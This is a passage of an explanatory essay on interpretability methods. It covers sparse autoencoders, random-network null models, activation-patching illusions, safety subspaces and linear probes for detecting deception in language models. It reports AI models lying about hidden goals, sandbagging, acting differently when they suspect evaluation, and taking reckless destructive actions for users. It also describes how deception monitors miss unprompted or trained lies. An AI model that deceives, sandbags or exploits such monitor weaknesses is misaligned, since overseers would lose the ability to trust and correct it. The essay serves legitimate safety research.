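The squared term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the sum penalises activity, with λ setting the balance. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild x as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both are exact, but the activity penalties are 7λ and 5λ, so training favours the single feature. The model that produced the vector may still handle the two coordinates separately, because the objective favours sparse descriptions whether or not they match how the model works.

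TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values of z. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) used this variant to interpret a transformer trained on neural recordings.

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label. Researchers therefore collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. To score the description, they check how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active. A high score shows that the description fits the feature's activity, but not that the model being studied uses the feature.

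### Features in random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model before training. In the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except the embeddings. As a further control, they ran the trained model on meaningless input, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

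They labelled 100 features per SAE and scored the labels by whether a language model could use them to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the meaningless input were near chance. The SAEs also rebuilt the activations of random models roughly as well as those of trained models.

The contrast with the meaningless input suggests that random networks do so well because they still give each word the same starting vector every time. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active on "Paris", and the label will be correct. Fresh noise at every token removes that regularity. Heap and colleagues also show that a random layer can preserve sparse structure in its input. If x = Dz, where z is sparse, then multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, so z stays the same and only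 the directions change. In their simulations, random layers sometimes made the data look even sparser, but the paper leaves open which effect explains the results in transformers.

The trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens activated each feature. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature active on a single token and 3 bits for one spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In the random models, it stayed lower and did not show the same rise. But entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, since the meaningless input also gave consistently high values.

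They conclude that high average scores don't show that an SAE has found learned computations, and they recommend routinely using random networks as a baseline. They state that they are not claiming SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

Earlier studies gave more encouraging results. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that label scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap's group also found a gap in its smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. If that trend continues, the scores will be least informative for the large models that overseers care about most. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure about chess from a trained transformer than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that many concepts in language are tied to rare words, so a random network can preserve them, whereas a useful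 chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

### Dictionaries with random parts

A dictionary can also be wrong when the network is trained. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four SAE designs each explained 71 percent of the variance. The TopK design recovered 43 percent of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while another design found 3 of the 3,200. An SAE can therefore recover the true features under favourable conditions, but its reconstruction score isn't enough to determine whether it has.

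On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they had fixed the feature directions, or the rules for activating features, at random values. A looser version let the directions move during training as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The main comparisons look damaging:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
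|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Most of these close results come from the looser version, which is less random than it sounds because the SAE can still learn a good deal. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature, and turning it 37 degrees towards that feature raises the cosine to about 0.6.

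With fixed random directions, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The editing score gives equal weight to whether the intended fact changed (Paris is now in Japan) and whether other facts stayed the same (people there still speak French). An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, so the random directions were less effective than their scores suggest. In one comparison, though, they detected concepts as well as the ordinary SAE, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

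Korznikov and colleagues cite several groups that found that SAEs generalised poorly between tasks or underperformed in applications. They also cite Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Those features could all be real, since each SAE could have learned a different part of a larger set. Failing to find a feature for deception in one SAE is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

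Defenders of SAEs can fairly reply that these features are not imaginary, because a random network still transforms its input and an SAE may describe that simple transformation accurately. But if so, a well-labelled feature need not reflect anything the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general, and say that a design which clearly beat their baselines would provide stronger evidence of real features.

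### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis, they found places in the scan where the signal predicted the emotional content. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 10,000 places that contain only noise and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false positive in each, about 500 will look significant.

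*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a more serious form. It tested a randomly initialised BERT on 300 sentences from film reviews. Before correction for multiple tests, many principal components of the network's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations, but an effect can be far above chance and still be no larger than in a random network.

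The paper separates four ways an explanation can go wrong:

1. Estimation error: the result changes with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or comes from uncorrected multiple tests.
2. Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when a researcher looks for a straight line and the model uses a circle.
3. Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
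4. Mismatch: the measurement doesn't match the claim, as when a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept and reports that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparison with random networks exposes many mismatches. Non-identifiability is the deepest problem because more of the same data doesn't solve it.

It can arise in two ways. The first is underspecification, where the observations fit several explanations, as when two probes read different directions but agree on every test sentence. This mainly affects methods that predict, such as probes and SAEs. The second is overdetermination, which mainly affects methods that intervene. Here the network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone.

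A small example shows why overdetermination makes mechanisms hard to identify. Suppose an input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit to 0 leaves the output correct, so the other appears to be the whole mechanism. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because the two explanations are the same size. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 does help, because the output becomes 1, which the explanation based on B alone can't account for. The same test on B rules out A alone. An engineer who wanted to remove the behaviour would have to disable both units.

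The remedy for underspecification is to limit what counts as an explanation, for example by requiring simpler probes. Overdetermination requires more varied interventions, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which ones will separate the pathways.

### Testing a result against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a straightforward test. The researcher runs the same method on the real network and on B randomised copies, then computes

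p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05.

The paper applied the test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks each time. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the pretrained BERT, but the test couldn't distinguish BERT from the random copies at any layer. The gap between them did widen in later layers, so BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Much of the information the probe uses probably comes from words such as "awful", which a random network also keeps distinct. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on BERT than on the random networks only in the middle layers.

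The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. Here the random copies kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the end of the network, while the trained layers slightly improved it. By the last layers, the difference between trained and random was highly significant. The trained layers therefore add some spatial information, but far less than a researcher would have concluded by comparing the probe only with guessing.

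The null model determines what the comparison tests. Randomising everything tests whether training contributed anything, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers contributed anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that passing such a test is "a low bar". A feature that passes may still be a by-product with no causal role.

### How a patch can create its own pathway

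Researchers usually turn to interventions to settle whether a model uses something. In activation patching, they run a model on one input, save part of its internal state, and insert it while the model processes another input. If inserting part of the state from "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes the model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", that part seems to carry the location. A more precise version replaces only the component along one direction v of length 1. If the direction's value is p in the source state and q in the state h that receives the patch, the result is

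h + (p − q)v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can mislead. Its example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three internal units with values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so only the third unit carries x to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

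Suppose the network is processing 1, so its state is (1, 0, 1). We patch in values from its state for 5, which is (5, 0, 5). Patching only the first unit gives (5, 0, 1), and the output is still 1. Patching only the second unit changes nothing, because it is 0 in both states. Now suppose we patch along the direction halfway between these two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The component along v is 5/√2 in the source state and 1/√2 in the receiving state, so the patch adds (4/√2)v, which is (2, 2, 0). The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

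The patch has exactly the effect we would expect if the direction stored the number, but neither of the units the direction combines normally carries the number to the output. The difference in the disconnected unit pushes the dormant unit to 2, a value it never takes without the patch.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task, in which the right completion is the name that appears only once in the sentence. Some attention heads detect whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that information to predict the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but earlier work had found it contributes little to the task.

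They used distributed alignment search, which finds the direction that, when patched, best produces a chosen change in the output. They applied it to the MLP's internal activations and to the residual stream after the same layer, then removed the part of each direction that should have no effect. This part is easy to define for the MLP because its output matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions cannot affect the result. For the residual stream, they removed whatever the three main name-copying heads do not read.

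The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100 percent the preference disappears on average, and above that it reverses.

| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
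| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The residual-stream direction works almost as well without its disconnected part, while the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Patching one direction in the MLP also has a larger effect than patching the whole MLP, which is suspicious.

As a control, Makelov and colleagues repeated the search on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The direction they found had an even stronger effect than the original. The patch's success therefore depends mostly on where the MLP is in the network, rather than on anything it has learned.

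Editing facts raises the same problem. ROME, a method for changing a fact by adjusting one MLP's weights, can make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with patches along a single direction, and the patches stopped working once they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Such an edit may be useful, but its success doesn't show that the model stored the fact in the edited layer.

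### The reply from the method's developers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed distributed alignment search, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that such directions will be common in MLPs. But they regard these directions as facts about the geometry of a network's representations and reject the word "illusion".

They argue that the test for an illusion can also reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore makes the unit that carries the signal look illusory.

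This calculation leaves the vector shorter than 1, but Makelov and colleagues patched along directions of length 1. Lengthening the vector to 1 gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the good direction passes after all. The misleading direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector pointing the same way. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate the two directions in this tiny network, though not for the reason they give. GPT-2 has many more dimensions, and there the test does separate the MLP from the residual stream.

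They also object that the MLP direction switched only 4.2 percent of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A large percentage reduction in preference can leave the answer unchanged. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argued that a model often divides such a task among several components, so one that shifts the preference by almost half still matters. Both points are reasonable, but the low switching rate doesn't explain why a random MLP works even better.

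The criticism of the facts experiment is stronger. The search there fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it could find a direction that produces the desired answer without representing anything general about locations. The name experiment avoided this problem by testing on new names, objects and sentence patterns.

Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got nearly the same results, with about 70 percent of answers switched in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. The two groups therefore agree on the measurements and on where the useful direction is, but they disagree about what would make an explanation true. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of the three-unit network makes the misleading direction the one that appears to carry the signal. Their case against that direction depends on treating a model's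 components, such as MLPs and attention heads, as meaningful units.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that causal abstraction, the framework behind distributed alignment search, can produce explanations even for random networks. If a method has enough freedom in how it matches an explanation to a network's activations, the explanation can pass intervention tests even if the network doesn't work that way.

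### Null models for interventions

A causal test therefore needs a null model, just as a correlation does. A search for a direction that changes the output is likely to find one, so researchers need to check whether the same search also succeeds where the mechanism is absent. The random MLP is a good control because it leaves the rest of GPT-2 intact. Randomising the whole model would be a weaker control because it would also destroy the later heads that turn the patched signal into a name.

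Researchers should also check whether the patched state ever occurs naturally. In the three-unit network, a unit that is otherwise always 0 took the value 2, which would have revealed the problem. Light-driven gamma raises the same concern in neuroscience. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which all the information at a token position has to pass through, and then tracing which components write to the direction. In GPT-2, only the heads that detect the repeated name's position wrote to the residual-stream direction in a way that depended on the order of the names.

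These controls matter for oversight because an intervention can steer a model without showing how the model normally works. If changing a direction makes a model answer honestly, the change may be useful for steering. But the patch may have created a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, in which case monitoring that direction would reveal little about whether the model is being honest when nobody intervenes.

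## Safety subspaces and deception probes

Some researchers propose using parts of a model as safeguards. They suggest that safety training occupies its own directions in a model's weights, and that engineers could protect those directions during later training. Another proposal is that a probe can detect deception from a model's activations. Anthropic already uses related measurements when it assesses new models.

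### A subspace for safety

After training a language model to predict text, developers align it by training it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Further training can weaken this alignment, even when the new data are harmless. Several proposed defences assume that the largest weight changes made during alignment define a "safety subspace". If that subspace contained safety and little else, engineers could remove the part of a later update that interferes with it and keep the rest.

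In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the weights before alignment from the weights after it and computed the singular vectors of the difference. They took the span of the leading singular vectors as the proposed safety subspace and used projection to split any later weight update into parts inside and outside it. As controls, they built subspaces from a random selection of the same singular vectors and from the singular vectors of a random matrix.

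They then trained the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update inside a subspace. A quarter of the directions held about a quarter of an update's squared length, whether the directions came from alignment or from a random matrix. But changes along the leading alignment directions had more effect on behaviour than changes along random ones. The table compares the leading quarter of the singular vectors with a random quarter. Another language model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

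| Model | Maths accuracy, random quarter | Maths accuracy, leading quarter | Harmfulness, random quarter | Harmfulness, leading quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.16 | 0.21 | 3.11 | 3.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.66 | 1.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.55 | 1.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.44 | 1.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 1.91 | 2.34 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, but the table supports this more strongly for harmful learning. Harmfulness rose more along the leading directions in all five models, while maths accuracy was clearly higher along them only in the two smallest. These directions may therefore have some special connection with safety.

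The subspace is still a poor defence. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, removing the part of the update inside the subspace lowered harmfulness and maths accuracy together. Removing the leading directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, for a similar reduction in harmfulness. In two Qwen models, general knowledge and refusals of harmless requests hardly changed, so general damage doesn't explain the results.

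They also compared the subspaces that different kinds of training change most. If the columns of Q and R are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two subspaces with k and m dimensions, the overlap is

|QᵀR|² / min(k, m)

where |QᵀR|² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. For two random 100-dimensional subspaces in 2,000 dimensions, it averages 0.05.

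Alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, so if a safety subspace existed, their updates should overlap the most. In the aligned models, however, the maths and harmful updates overlapped more than the alignment and harmful updates did. The maths and harmful updates started from the same weights and used the same training settings, which may account for some of their overlap. But this doesn't explain the result in the models that Ponkshe and colleagues trained for safety themselves, where the safety update overlapped most with the maths update, although the two started from different weights.

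Changing the leading alignment directions strongly affects the model's safety, but it also affects its performance on maths tests. The directions are therefore misnamed, because their effects are not specific to safety.

### Narrower directions for harm and refusal

The paper's title is broader than its results support, because the experiments tested only subspaces built from large changes. Its comparison of activations has a similar problem. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from maths prompts, but the overlap measure emphasises the directions with the most variance. Two almost identical subspaces could still differ along one direction with little variance, and that direction could carry the information about harm.

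Arditi and colleagues, whose work Ponkshe and colleagues cite, found one such direction, which controls refusal. Removing it stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *HARC* (2026) distinguishes this direction from another that represents whether a request is harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two are closely linked in the middle layers and diverge most in the late ones, and *HARC* reports the same structure in five model families. A monitor that reads only the refusal direction could therefore miss a request that the model represents as harmful but answers anyway.

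These results are compatible with Ponkshe's. A direction can control refusal in one version of a model without storing safety in a way that survives further training. A defence against fine-tuning needs that stability, which is a form of generality.

### Scores and false alarms

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of prompts that told a model to be honest or dishonest about simple facts. The probe scores each token of a response and averages the scores. They reported that it caught 96 percent of deceptive responses in a role-play test while flagging 1 percent of ordinary responses.

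*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges each response by its average token score. With the threshold set on averages, the detection rate fell to 73.2 percent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter how many lies the probe caught.

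Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose three deceptive responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The deceptive response scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest responses higher than deceptive ones.

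A probe with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the strict thresholds that monitoring requires. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified claims with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive cases at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, but only 18.9 percent at a rate of 1 percent. The transcripts came from agents running on Gemini, but the probe used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed them. The probe therefore couldn't have detected anything inside Gemini that was absent from the text.

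The rarity of deception matters too, as the rarity of a disorder does for a diagnostic test. If a share p of cases is deceptive, the detection rate is R and the false-alarm rate is F, then the share of alarms that are correct is

pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are deceptive. At the 2 percent threshold, the probe catches 57 of them and raises 1,998 false alarms, so under 3 percent of its alarms are correct. The stricter threshold halves the false alarms to 999 but catches only 19 deceptive cases, so under 2 percent of its alarms are correct. Even a probe that caught 96 percent of deceptive cases with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one.

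The probe could still be a useful first filter. A reviewer would expect to find about two deceptive cases in 2,055 chosen at random, compared with 57 in 2,055 flagged by the probe. However, *AgentDecept* gives its detection rate per task and its false-alarm rate per turn, and a task can take many turns. If honest tasks had 20 turns each and the errors were independent, a 2 percent false-alarm rate per turn would flag about a third of them.

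### Which components transfer

A probe may also fail on kinds of deception that were missing from its training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other settings. Its AUROC was 0.874 on answers to follow-up questions about insider trading, 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

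The activations did contain the information needed to detect deception in the new settings. When Yoo and Skapars reduced them to the 100 leading principal components of the role-play data, probes trained directly on each new setting scored between 0.869 and 0.950. They then selected components for a probe trained only on role-play, adding at each step the one that most improved its score in the new setting. With an average of 8 to 15 components, the score rose to about 0.93 on the insider-trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging.

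The search used labelled examples from the new settings, so its results show what is possible rather than how well a monitor would detect unfamiliar deception. But the scores came from examples held out of the search, so they don't simply reflect a chance fit to the examples it used.

Variance did not predict which components would transfer. Choosing the same number of components by variance worked as well only in the easiest setting. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily was no better than using all the components, probably because that probe relied on features specific to the role-play data. On sandbagging, a probe trained on role-play data scored below chance even when it used the components that best separated honest from deceptive answers in that setting.

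Yoo and Skapars also tried to select components without data from the new settings. They gave a language model the examples that activated each component most and least, and asked whether the contrast was likely to generalise. The 19 components the model rated highest closed 78 percent of the gap between the original probe and the selection found by search on the insider-trading reports, but only 25 percent on sandbagging. Comparing these components with many random sets of 19 would show how often a random set does as well.

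These results are about how well probes detect deception in new settings. They come from one model and one training dataset, and Yoo and Skapars did not remove the components to test whether the model uses them when it deceives.

### What a deception probe may be detecting

A probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies lies in its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing people with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, the false answers followed a persona prompt and the true ones followed an ordinary assistant prompt. Most probes did well on Llama 3.3 70B, but they could have been detecting the difference between the prompts.

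The researchers then placed both answers after the same persona prompt. The score of Goldowsky-Dill's main probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The score of a probe that Cooney's group had trained on the model's answer to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Goldowsky-Dill's role-play probe still scored 0.819.

Another test separated truth from obedience, which usually occur together. The prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probes had to compare "(13)", the correct answer in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", a wrong answer in the requested format. All the earlier probes scored below chance except one that had ranked role-played answers backwards. Many evidently scored disobedience as dishonesty. Ray and Maunsell used larger gratings in much the same way, to separate gamma rhythms from neuronal firing.

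Von Klinski and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training examples in which the instructions required a false answer. Their probe scored at least 0.976 in every test on Llama. They designed the training data for the obedience test, so its success there is unsurprising, but the persona results suggest a broader improvement. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe scored almost perfectly in all three tests of specific confounders but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

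It is debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A probe that follows the persona's beliefs fails by that standard, but it might succeed under a different definition.

Even perfect separation can have a simple cause. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, proposed a "conflict signature" based on singular values. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of the matrix of a response's hidden states, in descending order, the measure is

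1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / Σσᵢ

This measure is high when the eight leading directions leave much of the activity unexplained. In every pair, it was higher for the lie than for the honest answer to the same question, using 18 to 40 facts per model. But the lies followed a role-play instruction, while the honest answers followed a short question. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens to make them equally long. Repeated tokens add little variety, so an honest role-play of the same length would be a better control.

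A bluffing game with a cooperative version for comparison came closer to that, and the measure again separated every pair. The experiment covered only 24 facts for one model and 11 for the other, and all the lies came from one kind of game. Nyoma also found a direction for deception that a probe could read. Subtracting it never turned a lie into the truth in eight attempts, so there is no evidence that the model uses this direction when it lies.

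### Lies that nobody requested

In most of these experiments, a prompt asked the model to lie or gave it a role that required lying. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared such lies with lies that models told without being instructed to, which are closer to what overseers worry about. Its detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 on prompted deception but only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception.

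Cooney and colleagues instead trained models to keep secrets. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and training a model to say something false may change its beliefs or teach it an automatic response. They therefore built 13 models that mentioned a hidden belief in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers. One model, which believed its user was a woman, used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, then denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

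They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. The median for Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models, where 0.50 is chance. Cooney's "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The AUROC of Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. This probe still often scored lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated the two well.

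A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. More generally, proving that a model is lying requires some way of detecting the lie other than the method being tested, so the test set may leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of probes. The researchers trained probes on up to 153,000 transcripts, mostly artificial ones in which a model contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. Some of the probes combined information from many tokens and layers. They then tested the probes on agents with secret instructions to pursue a side task. In one set of scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the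 agent's actions. Results kept improving with more training data.

They also asked models with hidden goals about goals they had and goals they lacked. The models denied all of them, so an observer couldn't tell from the text alone which denials were lies. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models and as low as 0.63 for another. This is good evidence that a probe can read lying from a model's activations, and that the signal is somewhat specific to lying. But a simpler method did about as well. It compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying that it had lied, and its median score was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

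One model favoured a fictional company when the prompt identified the user as a business customer. The probe flagged 94 percent of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. For free users, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2 percent of its denials of that goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model didn't "believe" it had the goal with free users. An auditor who questioned it only as a free user would have missed the goal.

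False alarms also remain a problem for deployment. In the longer scenarios, Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask specifically about a hidden side task because vaguer questions raised too many false alarms, but an overseer may not know what to ask about.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among several, and the strong hope is that they will justify confident claims about what a model believes. *Telling FIBS* makes the weak hope more credible. The strong hope requires detectors that generalize, including to models trained to evade them, and nobody has shown that they do.

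### Internal measurements in system cards

Anthropic has used measurements of a model's internals in several system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the card, Anthropic used sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking to flag transcripts with activations at the 99th percentile, then grouped the transcripts and looked for worrying behaviour.

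If the percentile is calculated from the same transcripts, each feature will flag about 1 percent of them even if the model never deceives anyone. The number of flags therefore doesn't measure deception, and reviewers have to examine the transcripts for evidence. This use requires only readability, and a wrongly named feature wastes reviewers' time but doesn't by itself determine any conclusion about the model. Finding no worrying flags would be weak evidence of honesty, because the chosen features may not respond to every kind of deception.

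Anthropic also looks for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness* reports such signs in the model's activations for about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of all tests. If suspicion prevented all misbehaviour in the 29 percent, the rate in the other tests would be 2.8 percent. That correction is small, but it holds only if the measurement finds every case of suspicion.

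One of Anthropic's tools is a model that describes activations in words. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, says the tool can invent details, so Anthropic treats a concept as well supported when it appears consistently in the descriptions across positions. This reduces random errors, but nearby activations contain much of the same information, so a systematic error could also recur across positions.

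*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested similar tools on two smaller open models. A language model used the descriptions to pick the true account of a conversation from similar false ones. A score of 0 percent meant the descriptions didn't help, and 100 percent meant perfect ranking. The descriptions scored 12 percent for one model and about 25 percent for the other, while using the conversation itself scored 92 to 100 percent. When a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer, a linear probe could detect this in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Anthropic's tool may be better, but fluent descriptions need this kind of test before anyone relies on them.

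Interventions could support stronger claims. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes experiments that inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated and examined the effects on its behaviour. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes the same approach for Mythos. A change in behaviour would be evidence that the model uses these representations, but not yet that they are specific to evaluation.

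The effect of steering with a direction can be hard to predict from the direction's label. The *White-Box Interpretability* notes report that adding directions for positive emotions to Mythos Preview increased destructive actions, while adding directions for negative emotions reduced them.

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to help a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. If the signal is specific to transgression, it should stay low when the model does something equally destructive with permission, such as deleting files that the user wants gone. Even then, this would be evidence that the information can be read from the model, not that the model uses it.

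Anthropic also planned to use internal directions as a safeguard in a released model. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company announced Fable 5 would limit help with developing frontier AI models in a narrow set of cases, using methods such as steering vectors, without telling the user. After strong criticism, it reversed the decision within 48 hours. Such a safeguard must affect only the requests it targets, because a misdirected vector would worsen answers to legitimate questions. Hiding the safeguard would also have made its false alarms harder to find, because users would not have known which poor answers to report.
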